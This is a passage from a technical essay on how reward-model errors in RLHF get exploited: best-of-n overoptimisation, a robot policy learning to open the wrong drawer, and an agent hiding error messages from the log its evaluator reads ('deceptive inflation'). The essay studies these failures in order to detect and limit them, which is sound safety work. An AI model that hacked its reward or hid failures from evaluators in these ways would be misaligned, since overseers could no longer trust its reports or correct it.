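An error rate gives every mistake in the test data equal weight, so a rare kind of mistake adds little to it. Suppose A's only fault is that it prefers proofs that cite a nonexistent theorem, and such proofs appear in one test comparison in a thousand. A's error rate is then at most 0.1%, but a policy trained against A could learn to cite an invented theorem in every proof.

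Regret measures this kind of harm better. It is the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produced. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data give every situation and action some probability. But for any fixed error above zero, under some realistic data distributions a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret. The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't remove the problem.

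The two results are compatible because "low enough" depends on how rare the worst behaviour is in the data. If that behaviour makes up one case in 10,000, a reward model can be wrong about it every time and still have an average error of only 0.01%. A language model can write so many different responses that some harmful kinds will be far rarer than that, and no developer could confirm that the average error is low enough to rule out mistakes on them.

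Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show how the possible damage grows as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{error in the policy's average reward} \;\le\; C \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the training data}}$$

The coefficient $C$ is 1 if the policy's responses have the same distribution as the training data, and larger if they don't. If the only change is that the unsupported share rises from 20% to 50%, then

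$$C = \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.8}} = 1.25$$

A typical error of 0.2 on the training data could therefore become an error of up to 0.25 in the policy's average reward. However, the developer can't measure the 0.2, because it includes the error on unsupported cases. The bound also requires overlap. If the policy writes something that had no chance of appearing in the training data, $C$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

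A reward model's accuracy has also been a weak predictor of how well the resulting policy performs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the inputs to several reward models and measured how their accuracy changed. The correlation between these changes and the resulting policies' win rates was only −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

### Picking the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The policy generates $n$ responses independently, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Nothing is retrained, so the effect is easy to calculate.

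Suppose 2% of a policy's responses are hard to judge, and the reward model always scores these above the rest. The best of 16 will be easy to judge only if all 16 are, so the chance of returning a hard one is

$$1 - 0.98^{16} = 27.6\%$$

| Responses to choose from | Hard-to-judge responses returned, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% |
| 16 | 27.6% |
| 64 | 72.6% |
| 256 | 99.4% |

These are upper limits. If hard responses have the same distribution of scores as easy ones, the share stays at 2% for every $n$. If scores in both groups are normally distributed and hard responses average one standard deviation higher, the best of 16 will be hard to judge about 8% of the time. The calculation also assumes that every prompt has the same 2% chance of a hard response. If 2% of prompts produce only hard responses and the rest produce none, selection can't change the share.

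As $n$ grows, the highest scores matter more than the average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n as a competition between the top scores of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers are more likely to score above 1 (50% against 31%), but incorrect ones are about 17 times as likely to score above 4. Choosing from a few responses therefore helps, but choosing from thousands mostly selects incorrect answers with extreme scores.

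Yu, Wu and Block (2026) observed this rise and fall in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using a small Llama model and a public reward model. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

A better selection method can't fully make up for an inaccurate reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for any method there is a possible true reward function under which its regret is at least

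$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^* \times \text{mean squared error}}$$

$C^*$ measures how rarely the original policy gives the best responses. If it gives them 1% of the time, $C^*$ is 100. With a typical error of 0.1 in the reward model's scores, the regret can then be at least 0.25, no matter how many responses the method samples.

You can't detect the problem from the reward model's own scores. Wu had a small language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then used reward models trained on partly swapped labels to pick the best. Every reward model's scores for the chosen responses rose with $n$, the number of responses to choose from. But when half of the labels had been swapped, the chosen responses scored no higher on a reward model trained on the original labels. The experiment didn't measure what people would have thought of the responses.

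The scores were bound to rise because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 16, so a rising score is no evidence that a policy is improving. The scores were still correlated with length, so they weren't random. The correlation was 0.39 for the reward model trained on half-swapped labels and 0.16 for the one trained on the original labels.

### Predicting whether the unsupported share will rise

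The developer can partly predict the effect of training from the policy's responses before it starts. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the policy to move away from its original behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $r$ the reward, the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\text{original probability} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

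Suppose that, for some prompt, 20% of the policy's responses are unsupported, and these all score 1.39 points higher than the others. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies their odds by $e^{1.39} \approx 4$, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the unsupported share rises to 50%. Under a strong penalty, any kind of response becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all responses to the same prompt.

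*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on robots. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Robometer looked accurate overall because most other failures achieved little and scored low.

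| Outcome before training | Share of attempts | Average Robometer score | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | +10.2 points |
| Opened the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +10.9 points |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.32 | – |

A developer who checked only Robometer's overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have approved the training. Rewarding the true outcome instead raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which could be chance. The same policies also opened the wrong drawer more often on a physical robot, in 24.2% of trials compared with 8.3% before training.

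The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack one of two cubes. Luo and colleagues predicted that it would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Such failures rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

The developer can't count how many long proofs are wrong, but they can still compare A's average score on unsupported responses with its average on all responses to the same prompts. This comparison requires no ideal labels. If the unsupported responses have the higher average, the developer should expect their share to rise. The check doesn't show whether the extra unsupported responses will be good or bad, and it becomes less reliable under strong optimisation, where the highest scores matter more than the averages.

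### Several rewards can fit the same feedback

Training can also exploit the difference between what a policy did and what the evaluator saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the evaluator reads. Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the agent hides it, because a hidden failure is harder to fix. Doing nothing is worth 0. An evaluator who sees no error message thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, for an expected value of −0.5. Hiding the error therefore lowers the true value from −4 to −5 but raises the evaluator's estimate from −4 to −0.5.

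Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. They prove that if a policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

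A developer who knows what evaluators see and believe can correct for some of this, but can learn from the feedback only the evaluator's average over outcomes that look the same. If two outcomes produce the same log and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, an average value of 6 is compatible with true values of 6 and 6, 2 and 10, or −88 and 100. The compatible reward functions form an identified set, which even unlimited feedback from the same evaluator can't narrow. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four small simulations, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three results to luck.

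The correction also depends on a good model of the evaluator. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when a reward is learned from human demonstrations, a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a huge error in the reward. But their proof uses behaviour designed to make the reward error large. Under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The condition held for many of the human biases they simulated.

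If several reward functions fit the feedback, the developer can calculate the largest loss each option could have under any of them, then choose the option for which this loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) turn this into a general method in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a learner estimates how strongly a person called Alice prefers one driving policy to another. Six pieces of feedback leave a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The best choice is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner who picked an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Alice's true preference was 0.39, but the feedback couldn't establish which policy she preferred because the range includes zero. The method gives the size of the remaining uncertainty, and Lazzati and Metelli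 recommend collecting more feedback if it is too large. For A after training, the same rule would give an error estimate of 29%, the midpoint of 4–54%, which could be wrong by up to 25 points either way.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Retraining the reward model for the new policy may reduce the error without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original comparisons but give more weight to those the new policy is more likely to produce:

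$$w = \frac{\text{new probability of response } a}{\text{old probability of response } a} \times \frac{\text{new probability of response } b}{\text{old probability of response } b}$$

If the new policy is three times as likely to write $a$ and twice as likely to write $b$, the comparison gets six times the weight. Reward model training then prioritizes fitting the comparisons with larger weights.

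Like any reweighting, this needs overlap, which language models formally satisfy because they give every possible text some probability. But if the old policy would write a certain kind of proof once in a billion responses, a dataset of 40,000 comparisons almost certainly won't contain one. The guarantee on the reward model's loss also weakens in proportion to the largest weight. Reweighting can't correct wrong labels, and extra weight on misjudged proofs would make the reward model learn more of the evaluators' mistakes.

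In tests on summaries, the share of a small model's outputs that beat the reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Most of this improvement may have come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues made the penalty measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To reduce noise, they also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01.

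### Deciding what to do with the trained policy

The developer should apply the worst-case bound to the policy they have trained:

1. Sample new comparisons between the trained policy's own responses, using prompts like those it will get in practice.
2. Sort them into supported and unsupported cases by the same rule as before.
3. Measure A's error on the supported ones again instead of reusing the 8%.
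4. Calculate the bound. If A's supported error is still 8%, the cutoff is still an unsupported share of about 7.6%.
5. If the bound is too high, limit optimisation, abstain on some cases or collect labels.

Step 3 sometimes finds no exploitation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward model against an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small policy wrote during each training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had not learned to exploit the reward model. But every case is supported when there is an answer key, so this is weak evidence about long proofs.

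Limiting optimisation means using an earlier version of the policy, a stronger KL penalty or a smaller $n$. If hard responses start at 2% and could always score highest, choosing the best of 3 keeps their share below 7.6%, but choosing the best of 4 doesn't. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training slowed the growth of wrong-object failures but didn't prevent it, and that the reward itself had to change. They rendered the simulated scene again with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so the robot gained nothing by opening the wrong drawer.

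Abstaining means leaving some cases to people. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 new comparisons are unsupported. Under the worst-case bound, A can handle all the supported cases but only 411 of the unsupported ones, because 400 known errors plus 411 possible ones make up 15% of 5,411 cases. People would have to handle the other 4,589.

New labels should come from the trained policy's outputs, because an audit of the original unsupported cases may not describe the new ones. A random audit of these outputs would measure A's current error. To repair the reward function, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects preferences between the outputs of a trusted reference policy and those of the policy optimised for the current reward. The reward's mistakes are most likely to show in the optimised policy's outputs. The developer then has to repeat the check, since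 training against the repaired reward will shift the outputs again.

Between audits, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreement between verifiers and looking for responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support. It also advises testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it.

### The cost of pessimism

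Under the worst-case bound, the developer leaves 4,589 of the new comparisons (46%) to people. If A's true error on unsupported cases is 30%, as in the first audit, A would have ranked about 3,200 of these correctly. An AI system might also be most useful on these tasks, because people find them so hard. A new audit with the same result as the first would reduce the number left to people to about 3,365.

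Some of the downside comes from how we define the worst case. Standard robust methods choose the policy with the highest value under the least favourable reward function. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimises the largest possible regret. Suppose two responses score 1.0 and 0.6, and the scores could be wrong by a total of 1 point.

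| Rule | How often the policy gives the higher-scoring response | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 100% | 0.60 |
| Maximise the worst-case value | 50% | 0.70 |
| Minimise the worst-case regret | 70% | 0.42 |

The standard robust method gives both responses equally often, as if the scores contained no information about which was better. Minimising regret still favours the higher-scoring response but hedges against a mistake. In experiments, a separate reward model stood in for true quality and scored the trained policies. The regret method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for ordinary training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The standard robust method was too cautious and reached only 0.79.

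Caution can also be applied selectively, to unusual responses. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They took a large prediction error as a sign that a response was unusual, and lowered its score. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy with 512 responses rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BBH-Hard it rose from 1.7% to 11.0%, and to 22.1% when they ignored the reward model's score and chose the most typical response. But unusual responses aren't always the ones that are hard to judge. A fluent proof with a hidden gap may look typical and avoid the penalty, while a correct proof that uses a new idea may be penalised.

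How much caution is worthwhile depends on how the output will be used. If a mathematician will check each proof before using it, a wrong proof wastes some reading time, and refusing to attempt hard problems would probably be worse. If software will act on the output unchecked, the developer has a much stronger reason to use the worst-case bound.
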